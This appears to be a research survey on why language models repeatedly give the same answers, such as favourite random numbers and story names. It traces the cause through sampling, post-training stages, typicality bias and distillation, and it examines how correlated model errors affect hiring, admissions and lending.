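The model always avoided its most common answer when told to, but when choosing numbers it then kept giving another one. So its tendency to repeat one number is not limited to 42.

People also favour certain numbers, though less strongly. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Across their data and three earlier studies, 28% of 1,770 people said 7.

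Newer models differ widely in how often they repeat an answer to the 1 to 100 question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of calls, but GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its answers. The agreement rate between two runs of a model can't be higher than the share of its most common answer, so it is at most about 11% for GPT-5.4, compared with at least 60% for GPT-4o.

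### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200, so it used the instruction only to identify the more likely option.

With the 70/30 instruction, the model's token score for A was 14.75 higher than its score for B. Without any instruction about probabilities, the gap was 6.5, so asking for a mixture made the answer more certain.

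At temperature *T*, a gap of *g* makes the higher-scoring option e^(*g*/*T*) times as likely as the other. With a gap of 14.75, B would appear about once in 2.5 million calls at temperature 1 and once in 1,600 at temperature 2, the highest that OpenAI allows. To get 70/30, the ratio has to be 7/3, which requires

*T* = 14.75 / ln(7/3) ≈ 17

A temperature that high would also flatten the scores of all other tokens in the vocabulary, so the reply would probably be neither A nor B.

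The gap in score between 42 and the other numbers must be much smaller, since the model gave other numbers 22% of the time. A higher temperature would spread the answers more, but it could never make them all equally likely, because unequal scores stay unequal when divided by the same temperature.

Other sampling settings explain little of the concentration. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability of each number from open models' token probabilities instead of sampling answers. He multiplied the probabilities of the number's tokens by the probability that the model then stops, so that the probability of "1" would not include cases where the model goes on to write "17". He then compared the distributions with and without a common setting that discards the least likely tokens. He measured the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute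 differences between two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The setting typically moved the distribution by only 0.035, so most of the concentration was already in the models' token probabilities.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model might fail to produce a 70/30 mixture because it can't represent one. Jang and colleagues tested this by comparing ten prompts on five target distributions, including a fair coin and a 70/30 split. Eight of the prompts asked for one answer per call. Some of these told GPT-4o about its bias, showed it 20 sample answers or had it reason first. The average distance from the target stayed between 0.43 and 0.52.

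One of these prompts asked the model to carry out a sampling algorithm in writing by naming a random number between 0 and 1 and converting it into an answer. For the 70/30 target, a number below 0.7 meant A. Every number the model wrote for this target was between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. The model followed the algorithm correctly but had no source of randomness.

The other two prompts asked for the whole distribution in one call, either as a list of 20 sample answers or as a set of probabilities. With these prompts, the average distance was only 0.03. Five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also did very well with the list.

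This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the prompts stated the target and the model mostly had to restate it. Jang and colleagues ran a harder test, giving GPT-4o 100 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys without the results. When the model answered each question as 100 different personas, the pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from those of real respondents. When it estimated in a single call how people would answer, the distance was 0.22. The estimates are still well off, but they contain information about the spread of opinion that the persona answers lose.

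The 20 answers in the list are not independent draws. When the list had only one entry, the model failed as badly as before. For the fair coin, it tended to alternate heads and tails. Across ten calls, it arranged its 20 answers in almost the same order each time. Two copies of the model will therefore write nearly the same list, and they will still collide if each takes the first entry. Using outside software to draw at random from the list avoids this problem, and a remedy called verbalized sampling is based on that idea.

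### Comparing models before and after post-training

If post-training causes the concentration, base models should spread their answers more. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on five targets:

| Model | Average distance, base | Average distance, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

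The base models also sampled poorly. All three missed both uneven five-option targets by at least 0.30. On the 70/30 target, the post-trained Llama came closer than its base model, with a distance of 0.02 compared with 0.15. Post-training therefore seems to amplify an existing weakness, but not on every target.

Base models do better when the task is only to spread their answers evenly. Ansari asked for a random integer from 1 to 30 and compared 15 pairs of base and post-trained models, counting only valid answers. In every pair, the post-trained model was further from a uniform distribution. The base version of OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave its most likely number a probability of 4.5%, close to the ideal 3.3%. Post-trained Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of 99.96%. But some base models also strongly favoured certain numbers. The base version of Qwen3-8B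 had a distance from uniform of 0.475, almost as large as the post-trained OLMo-2's 0.520.

In both studies, the base models saw a few example questions and answers, while the post-trained models saw an ordinary chat request. Jang and colleagues removed this difference with a test that changes only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They subtracted the base model's weights from the post-trained model's and added back a fraction α of the difference:

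weights = base + α × (post-trained − base)

At α = 0, this gives the base model, and at α = 1 the post-trained one. Values above 1 exaggerate the effect of post-training. For OLMo-2, they used only its first stage of post-training. The table shows the average distance from the five targets:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
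| Qwen2.5 | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The distance grows with every step, apart from one tiny dip. This is strong evidence that the change in weights causes the problem. The chat format may add to it, since Qwen2.5 scored 0.540 with its usual format and 0.459 without it. About three quarters of the increase over the base model remains when the prompt is held fixed.

Further training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model and was trained to predict trillions more tokens, but it was not trained as an assistant. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

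These comparisons cover models with at most 8 billion parameters. Developers of the strongest models rarely release the base versions, so outside researchers usually can't run the same tests on those models.

### Which stage reduces variety

OLMo-2's developer also released the model after each stage of post-training, so Jang and colleagues could see where the distance grew:

| Stage | Average distance | Increase |
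|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | |
| After worked examples | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| After preference training | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 | 0.031 |

Each stage started from the result of the previous one, so the table can't show what a stage would do on its own. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the answer depends on what came before. They studied Olmo 3, a later model with three published training paths from one base model. The Think path produces a reasoning model, the Instruct path produces one that answers directly, and RL-Zero applies only reinforcement learning. On 15 kinds of task, including summaries, stories and code, they generated 16 answers per request and measured how far apart the embeddings were. The middle columns show each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's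 variety:

| Training path | Worked examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Preference training removed far more variety in the Instruct path than in the Think path, probably because the Think model had little variety left by then. This may explain why some earlier studies found the largest loss in preference training and others found it in training on worked examples. Both findings could be correct for the models tested.

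The content of the worked examples seems to matter a great deal. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million reasoning texts written by only two other models. The Instruct model started from the weights the Think model had then and trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which raised its variety from 38% of the base level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues credit the wider sources, but the second set also differed in other ways, such as having no reasoning texts. A proper test of their explanation would change only the number of sources.

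Theory also suggests that training on examples need not narrow a model's answers. Skobelev and colleagues proved a limit on how far a model's agreement rate can be from that of the people it imitates:

|agreement of model − agreement of people| ≤ √KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much worse the model predicts people's answers than the best possible predictor would. As the predictions approach that ideal, the model's agreement rate must approach people's. Four models trained on enough real survey answers all came close to the human level of variety. Worked examples can therefore teach a model variety, but a model that learns from a few sources with little variety will tend to show little variety too.

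Reinforcement learning gives a different reason to expect narrow answers. If the reward depends on one answer at a time, the best strategy is to always give the answer most likely to score well. Suppose A is correct 70% of the time and B 30%. A model that always says A is right 70% of the time, while one that says A 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, which suggests that this pressure need not be strong in practice. But RL-Zero was also much less reliable than the finished Think model. Its versions solved 50–61% of a set of school maths problems on the first try, while Think solved 93%.

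Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Removing wrong answers can hardly explain why a model keeps naming the same city or number, because nearly all the alternatives are valid.

The reasoning format didn't explain the loss of variety either. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell on many tasks, but the answers became no more varied on most of them. Stories were a small exception.

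### Typicality bias

Preference training could favour common answers even if the raters are careful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They represent a rater's judgement as

reward = quality + α × log *p*(reply)

Here *p*(reply) is the probability that the base model gives to the reply, used to measure how typical the reply is. α (unrelated to the fraction in the weight test) is the strength of the bias.

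Preference training looks for a model that earns high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. A second number, β, sets the penalty for moving away. The best solution to this trade-off gives each reply a probability proportional to

*p*(reply) × e^(reward/β)

Substituting the first formula into this turns it into

*p*(reply)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

If several replies are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and cancels. Their relative probabilities then depend only on the base model's probabilities raised to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability toward the replies that were already most likely. If α equals β, the power is 2, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. Even a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would not prevent this, because it would reproduce their bias.

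To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct and had also scored for helpfulness. They measured typicality with two base models and estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero. When a reply was one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair, its odds of being rated more helpful were 42–47% higher.

But equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may also be more probable under a base model. Some of the estimated bias could therefore be a preference for better replies. We also can't use the estimates to predict how much a one-word answer would be sharpened, because they are based on the average log-probability per token in longer replies, and the amount of sharpening would depend on a developer's choice of β.

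Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation. Mistral was post-trained on worked examples without reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to its public description, yet its distance from the targets more than doubled. About two fifths of OLMo-2's increase also came before its preference training. The bias could still enter earlier, through the worked examples, if people choose familiar-sounding ones or if the examples come from models that have already had preference training.

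### How a particular number becomes the favourite

The typicality formula also predicts which answer will be most common after post-training. Raising probabilities to a power doesn't change their order, so among equally good replies, the base model's most likely answer should remain the most likely. In Ansari's data, it changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. The base version of Gemma 3 4B answered 17 slightly less often than if it had chosen evenly among the options, but the post-trained version almost always answered 17. Qwen3-1.7B's most common answer changed from 17 to 15 after post-training.

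This counts against typicality bias as the source of favourite numbers, though it doesn't rule the bias out. Many of the base models had only a slight favourite, so a change of prompt or an earlier stage of training could have put another number ahead. Raters may also prefer 17 to 20 when they ask for a random number, because 20 looks less random. Consistent with this, the post-trained models almost never picked a multiple of 10 when choosing from 1 to 100, while the base models did so about as often as chance would predict.

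Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people choose 7 because they want a number that looks spontaneous, which rules out even numbers and the ends of the range. Ansari's post-trained models also nearly always avoided the ends, and most preferred odd numbers when the range went up to 100. The models may have learned this from people's ideas of randomness, but avoiding round numbers is not part of Kubovy and Psotka's account.

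A very small change in the prompt or inside the model can change its favourite answer. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied Qwen3-4B, which strongly preferred 17 in one set of tests with numbers from 1 to 30 but said it in only 2% of replies when the range was 1 to 40. When they then switched off a single neuron, one of the many small units whose outputs combine to produce the scores, the share of 17s rose to 77% on wordings they had not used to find the neuron. Switching off any one of 100 randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

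Huang and Liu found neurons with similar effects in two related models, but found none that met their criteria in the larger Qwen3-14B or in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The experiment shows that one neuron can change which number a model prefers. They leave open how training produced the preference.

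## Finding out why models from different developers share answers

A model can give the same answer almost every time and still rarely match other models. In the random-number test by Jang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47, Gemini 3 Flash gave 42 and Llama 3.3 70B gave 53, each in at least 89% of calls, so no two of these models could match more than 18% of the time. GPT-5.4 most often gave 73, and DeepSeek V3.2 most often gave 1. Only the older GPT-4o shared its most common answer with another model. Like Gemini, it most often gave 42, so the two would match about 70% of the time.

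In the picking task of Ballestero and colleagues, by contrast, different models agreed 37% of the time on average, and nearly always when picking a car maker. Each model's tendency to repeat its own answers can't explain this, since two models that each repeat a different answer never match. Something must lead separately built models to the same answer, perhaps the text they learned from, the tastes of the people who rated their replies, datasets that several developers use, or the outputs of other models. More accurate models may also agree because they have fewer ways to differ.

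### How the same training can push models together or apart

Zhang and colleagues' account of typicality bias says that raters prefer familiar text, so preference training raises the base model's probabilities to a power. The effect on a pair of models depends on where they start. In an invented example, three answers are equally good, and post-training squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

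| Base probabilities of the two models | Cross-model agreement before | Cross-model agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 and 50/30/20 | 38% | 50% |
| 50/30/20 and 20/30/50 | 29% | 19% |

In both rows, each model's agreement with itself rises from 38% to 50%. Agreement between the two models rises only when they already had the same favourite. This may be why models name the same car maker but different random numbers. If no number from 1 to 100 is clearly the most common in the text that models learn from, small random differences in training could decide which one each model repeats.

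Raters with similar tastes could therefore make models more alike even if their developers shared no preference data. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed two post-training pipelines stage by stage and found that the stages after training on worked examples generally made answers more similar in meaning. This fits the explanation, but two developers that used the same preference dataset would see the same effect. To tell these causes apart, researchers could train models on separate datasets from similar raters. If cross-model agreement still rose, shared data could not be the reason. Similar raters are a plausible cause that has not yet been tested directly.

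### Favourites that come from the base model

Many developers train their base models on overlapping web text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists this overlap among the likely causes of similar answers, along with similar architectures, training objectives and fine-tuning.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether a model already has preferred answers before post-training. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B as an assistant on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. They then asked for 100 metaphors on each topic, and the model had a preferred comparison for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, but not for hope. These preferences probably came from pretraining, because the new examples couldn't have supplied them.

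Next, they tried to change the preferences by adding one example per topic. When the example used the model's existing favourite, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it used the sixth most common comparison, the share was only 1–12%. Comparisons with food did not catch on at all:

| Topic | Food in the added example | Most common comparison afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Time | sandwich | river, 48% |
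| Nostalgia | cupcake | photograph, 46% |
| Language | potluck | map, 34% |
| Doubt | sushi | shadow, 20% |
| Hope | ice cream | window, 13% |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a favourite but not introduce one. Their results are slightly less absolute, because the model did learn to compare time to food after five to seven copies of the example.

The experiment is good evidence that a model's favourites can come from pretraining, but it used only one base model, so it can't show that base models from different developers have the same favourites. The river may be one they share, since it also dominated the time metaphors that Jiang and colleagues collected from 25 models. For random numbers, however, post-training changed the favourite in 12 of Ansari's 15 pairs of models. A direct test would be to pretrain two models on text with no overlap and two more on the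 same text, then compare the agreement within each pair.

If shared text is the cause, word frequency alone probably doesn't explain the shared answers. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the pretraining text could not by itself predict which answers a model converges on. Models may instead learn from the text which examples people find salient. In that case, their favourites should resemble people's, but the two groups shared a favourite on only five of Ballestero and colleagues' twelve questions. However, the people were all in the United States, while the models' text comes from all over the world. People in an international sample might choose Tokyo and Toyota more often. Asking the picking questions in several countries and comparing the answers with word counts would help separate salience from frequency.

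### The lighthouse and its keeper

Stories show how models can share one choice and differ on the next. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 5,000 stories each, using requests as short as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "keeper" and the names Elias, Mara and Elara, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The table shows how often five of these words occurred per million words:

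| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | under 1 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

All four models often wrote about lighthouses and their keepers, but they tended to use different names. Gemini used Elias, GPT used Mara and OLMo used Elara, while Claude rarely used any of the three. The 88.3% figure therefore overstates how alike the stories are, because a story about Mara the baker counts as much as one about Elias in his lighthouse.

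Published fiction can't explain the pattern. In 2,700 recent novels, "lighthouse" occurs 5.5 times per million words and "Elias" 2.7 times. The rates are about as low in the fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data. Lighthouses are rare in amateur fiction too, mentioned in only 0.09% of 272,600 stories from a Reddit writing forum.

OLMo 3's post-training data is public too, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it. Of its 78,958 stories, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the worked examples, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that all current models were probably trained on preference data containing these words, which would explain why the pattern appears in models from four developers.

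That explanation is based on a word search, which can't show that these stories cause the pattern. Some of the 3,053 stories probably have nothing to do with it, because the search terms include ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor". The other three developers keep their training data private, but someone could remove the stories from OLMo's data, repeat the post-training and see whether the lighthouses disappear. Fortier and colleagues found that a single example was enough to strengthen a comparison their model already favoured, so it is plausible that so few stories could matter.

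A larger study of names found even more variety. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models and model variants write stories around a set of five pictograms in English, Spanish, French and German. With no instructions about names and the pictograms given as text, these were some of the most common choices:

| Most common name | Models |
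|---|---|
| Elara | Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.6 35B |
| Elias | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Ministral 3 14B |
| Tiber | Gemma 3 27B |
| Leo | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Mira | GPT-5.4 Nano |

Gemini and Gemma both come from Google but had different favourites, and Gemini shared its favourite with a model from the French company Mistral. A model's favourite could also change with the form of the request. Qwen 3.6 switched from Elara to Leo when it received the pictograms as an image instead of a list of words.

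These names do not reflect what parents choose. In English, Spanish and German, none of the models' five most common names was among the five most common in the civil registry. In French, Leo was the most common name both among the models' characters and in the registry, but it made up 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births. Models may say "rose" or "blue" partly because they have learned which answers stand out to people, but this does not explain well why they choose "Elara".

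One shared dataset would not by itself produce such different favourites. Models might learn a similar pool of candidate names and then come to favour different ones, though nobody has tested this on names. This would resemble the squaring example, where sharpening increases the differences between models that start with different leanings.

### Training on another model's answers

Models may have written much of the text that developers share. About three quarters of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data come from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets derived from it. The names of several other sources refer to R1 and QwQ, reasoning models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The name "Elara" occurs 108 times per million words in the post-training fiction but almost never in published novels, which also suggests that models wrote many of the post-training stories.

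Jiang and colleagues proposed contamination of this kind as one possible reason why DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used the same phrases, such as "sleek, without compromising", to advertise a phone case. They could not check this because the developers had not published details of how the models were trained.

Developers also deliberately train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is called distillation. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral distilled small models from its own larger ones. Using a teacher that had been through post-training made the student stronger, and the advantage lasted through the student's own preference training. That result concerns performance, so we can't infer from it whether a teacher's favourite answers last as well.

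Other experiments show that students can inherit preferences. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers used opinion training to change teachers' values. They then trained three students on the teachers' answers to ordinary tasks, such as exam questions and puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, and included no opinion questions. On average, all three students took on the teachers' values, even on topics the opinion training had not covered.

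The students might only have copied a habit of choosing a certain option. On the pronoun puzzles, teachers answered "1" on between 13% and 95% of the questions, depending on the teacher, although "1" was correct for 51%. But opinion training changed such habits much less on the exam questions, and values still passed to students through those questions.

*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) comes closer to a picking task. Its teacher models had hidden instructions naming a favourite animal and a favourite plant, and the students trained only on text that left the favourites out. The study found that more of this text can make the teacher's preferences easier to recover from the student. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from a set of candidates and found that abstract templates in the student's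 writing were a fairly strong clue.

A student model may repeat itself less than its teacher does. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), 20 students trained from the same starting weights on the same teacher outputs gave answers that varied slightly more than the teacher's. The difference is larger in Ballestero and colleagues' figures. When picking, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with itself 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the Llama 70B model that DeepSeek distilled from it, even though the student ran at a lower temperature. The two models could therefore have matched each other at most 51% of the time, the average of the two rates.

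Distillation therefore has stronger experimental support than the other routes between developers, but these studies don't show how much of the 37% it explains. A more direct test would be to distil the same base model from two different teachers and ask both students to name a city or a flower. If each student gave its own teacher's favourite, the teacher would be the cause.

### Accuracy and shared mistakes

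On questions with a right answer, two models can agree simply because both are correct. To exclude these cases, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University.

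| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected by chance when both err | 13% | 33% |
| Actual agreement when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. Models that share a company or an architecture agree more, but neither factor accounts for most of the agreement. On the Hugging Face questions, models of average accuracy that shared neither still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance.

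Some models from different developers may be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, but agreement that high would be very surprising if the models had been trained separately.

The comparison with chance probably exaggerates how similar the models are. It assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, but exam writers often include one meant to mislead. More accurate models miss mostly hard questions, where nearly all of them may choose the same wrong option. An error in the answer key would also inflate the similarity, because two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong. People fall for the same misleading options, so a human baseline would help here, as it does in the picking task.

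Accuracy can't directly explain agreement in a picking task, where every valid answer is equally correct. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) compared 12 models from four developers on two tasks. In the first, the models had to recover the hypothesis behind published experiments. The second called for varied ideas and had no single right answer. The models' outputs were more alike on the first task, but even on the second, outputs from different developers' models were nearly as similar as repeated outputs from one model. Some of that similarity comes from the models working on the same paper.

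Qiu and colleagues tested whether better models give more similar answers to open-ended requests by comparing newer generations with older ones. They took one model per year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five model families, and compared the answers on 25 measures of content, wording, structure and style. In newer generations, answers from the same model were more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but answers from different models were less alike on 14 of the 21 that changed significantly.

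The embeddings of whole answers grew more similar across models, so a study that used only embeddings would have found convergence. People in a separate test rated how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. Their ratings correlated at 0.42 with the embedding scores and at 0.61 with scores from a method that matches answers sentence by sentence. The finer measures therefore deserve at least as much weight, and they give little reason to think that progress alone is making models from different developers choose alike.

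Kim and colleagues also studied a task on which reasonable people can disagree. They had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and they rated 450 of the pairings by hand. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human rating. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65.

Part of this correlation comes from the method, because any mistake in the human rating enters both models' errors. If the human ratings were as noisy as each model's ratings, two models whose own errors were unrelated would still show a correlation of 0.5. The models' judgements are probably more alike than independent judgements would be, but the correlation of 0.65 overstates the difference.

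## Judging the risk in hiring, admissions and lending

Most people apply to several employers, so a mistake in judging a résumé does more harm when employers share it. A second application can help only if the second employer doesn't make the same mistake.

### Three employers and one applicant

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. A good applicant has a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of being rejected by all three if the employers' errors are independent, and a 20% chance if their errors are identical.

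| Employers that reject a good applicant | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 80% |
| One | 38.4% | 0% |
| Two | 9.6% | 0% |
| All three | 0.8% | 20% |

In both columns, a good applicant receives 0.6 wrong rejections on average, and every employer's error rate is 20%. Identical errors concentrate the wrong rejections on fewer people and increase the share of people who get three offers. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* to argue that testing each system separately misses the problem, since the individual error rates are the same in either case.

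Real employers fall in between. If the errors in their scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, for example, all three reject about 5% of good applicants. At 0.65, the correlation that Kim and colleagues found when language models rated résumés, all three reject about 7%. Their method overstates the overlap, so 7% is probably too high for those models.

### Who loses out when jobs are limited

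The arithmetic above assumes that each employer can accept any number of people. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, instead model a market with a fixed number of jobs, all of which get filled. The same number of people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Independent scores give each applicant more chances to do well somewhere, but firms respond to the extra qualifying applicants by raising the score they require.

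*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) illustrates this with three candidates and two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share a ranking, a given candidate misses out only when ranked last, which happens in 2 of the 6 possible rankings, or one third. If each firm has its own ranking, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also one third. With separate rankings, a candidate can miss out even when both firms rank them second, because each firm may hire its own favourite.

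Sharing a score changes who misses out. In Peng and Garg's model, a score is the applicant's true value plus a random error. Suppose Alice is a better applicant than Bob, but any single score has a 25% chance of putting Bob ahead. If all firms share one score, that chance stays at 25% however many firms there are. If each firm scores applicants independently, an applicant needs only one score above the bar, so only the highest one matters. As the number of firms grows, the chance that Bob's highest score beats Alice's shrinks towards zero. Together, the firms then hire almost only the best applicants, even though none of them sees another's scores.

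This result holds only if extreme errors are rare. If they are common enough, a high score mostly reflects luck, and independent scoring comes close to choosing at random.

In this model, applicants as a group do better with a shared score, because anyone who gets one offer gets all of them and can take their favourite. But some strong applicants become more likely to get no offer, so whether they prefer a shared score depends partly on how much risk they can tolerate.

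In the model, applying more widely also helps university applicants when their scores are independent, but not when the score is shared. Peng and Garg cite 2021–2022 figures from the Common App, a shared application system in the United States, showing that students who submitted 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

The argument from a fixed number of places is weaker for lending, because a bank can often approve one more good borrower without turning another away. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) gives the example of banks that use the same algorithm and so all reject the same people. If those banks also keep a fixed cutoff, shared errors can reduce the number of good borrowers who get a loan anywhere, as in the three-employer arithmetic.

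### How every firm can gain and all end up worse off

Sharing can also hurt the firms, even if the shared algorithm is better than what each of them had before. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show this with a simple model:

1. Two firms want to hire one person each from the same candidates, whose true value they don't know.
2. Each firm chooses how to rank the candidates. It can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it.
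3. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

In an invented example, there is one strong candidate and two equally weak ones. Each evaluator places the strong candidate as follows:

| Position of the strong candidate | Human evaluator | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 60% |
| Second | 30% | 20% |
| Last | 20% | 20% |

If both firms use human evaluators, the firm that goes first hires the strong candidate 50% of the time. Otherwise, the second firm chooses between the strong candidate and the remaining weak one. Its evaluator prefers the strong candidate 65% of the time. This is the 50% of cases where the evaluator ranks the strong candidate first, plus half of the 30% where the strong candidate ranks second, because in that half the weak candidate ranked higher has already been hired. The chance that one of the firms hires the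 strong candidate is therefore 50% + 50% × 65%, or 82.5%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list, and the strong candidate is one of those two 80% of the time.

Each firm goes first half the time, so its own chances of hiring the strong candidate are:

| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses a human** | 41.25% | 38% |
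| **This firm uses the algorithm** | 47.5% | 40% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. But when both adopt it, each firm's chance drops from 41.25% to 40%.

A firm whose competitor uses the algorithm still gains overall by using it too. When the firm goes first, the algorithm raises its chance of getting the strong candidate from 50% to 60%. This outweighs the loss when it goes second, where its chance is 20% with the algorithm and 26% with a human evaluator. The chance that one of the two firms gets the strong candidate is highest, at 85.5%, when exactly one of them uses the algorithm.

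Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such an algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. A firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

Only some standard models of ranking meet these conditions. In the Plackett–Luce model, it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking or use separate ones that are equally accurate. In another case, with 15 candidates, the second firm does better with the same ranking as the first than with a separate one.

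The losses in their examples are small. In one with three firms, the average value of a hire is 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 with human evaluators. In another, with two firms, the loss from sharing is about 4%. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their own source of advice, the best possible total is at most twice what they achieve, however many firms and sources there are. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that each source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A limit of two still allows a large loss, but the ratio in the invented example is only 85.5 to 80, or about 1.07.

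A shared algorithm doesn't have to lose information. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates and found that firms made the best hires when they shared a ranking that averaged all their separate scores. Independent rankings did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. The averaged ranking could be expensive to build, though, because someone still has to collect the information behind every score.

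They worry more that a shared system will stop learning. If it underrates someone early on, no firm hires that person, so no evidence arrives to correct the mistake. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options with unknown success rates, each taking the option with the better record so far. The simulated people failed to identify the better option more often when they all saw one record than when separate groups kept their own.

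### How often systems reject the same people

Deployed systems do fail on the same cases more often than independent systems would. Toups and colleagues examined nine commercial systems on 11 datasets, with three systems for each of three tasks. Multiplying the systems' error rates gives the share of cases that all three would get wrong if their errors were independent:

| Task and dataset | Error rates | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in practice |
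|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
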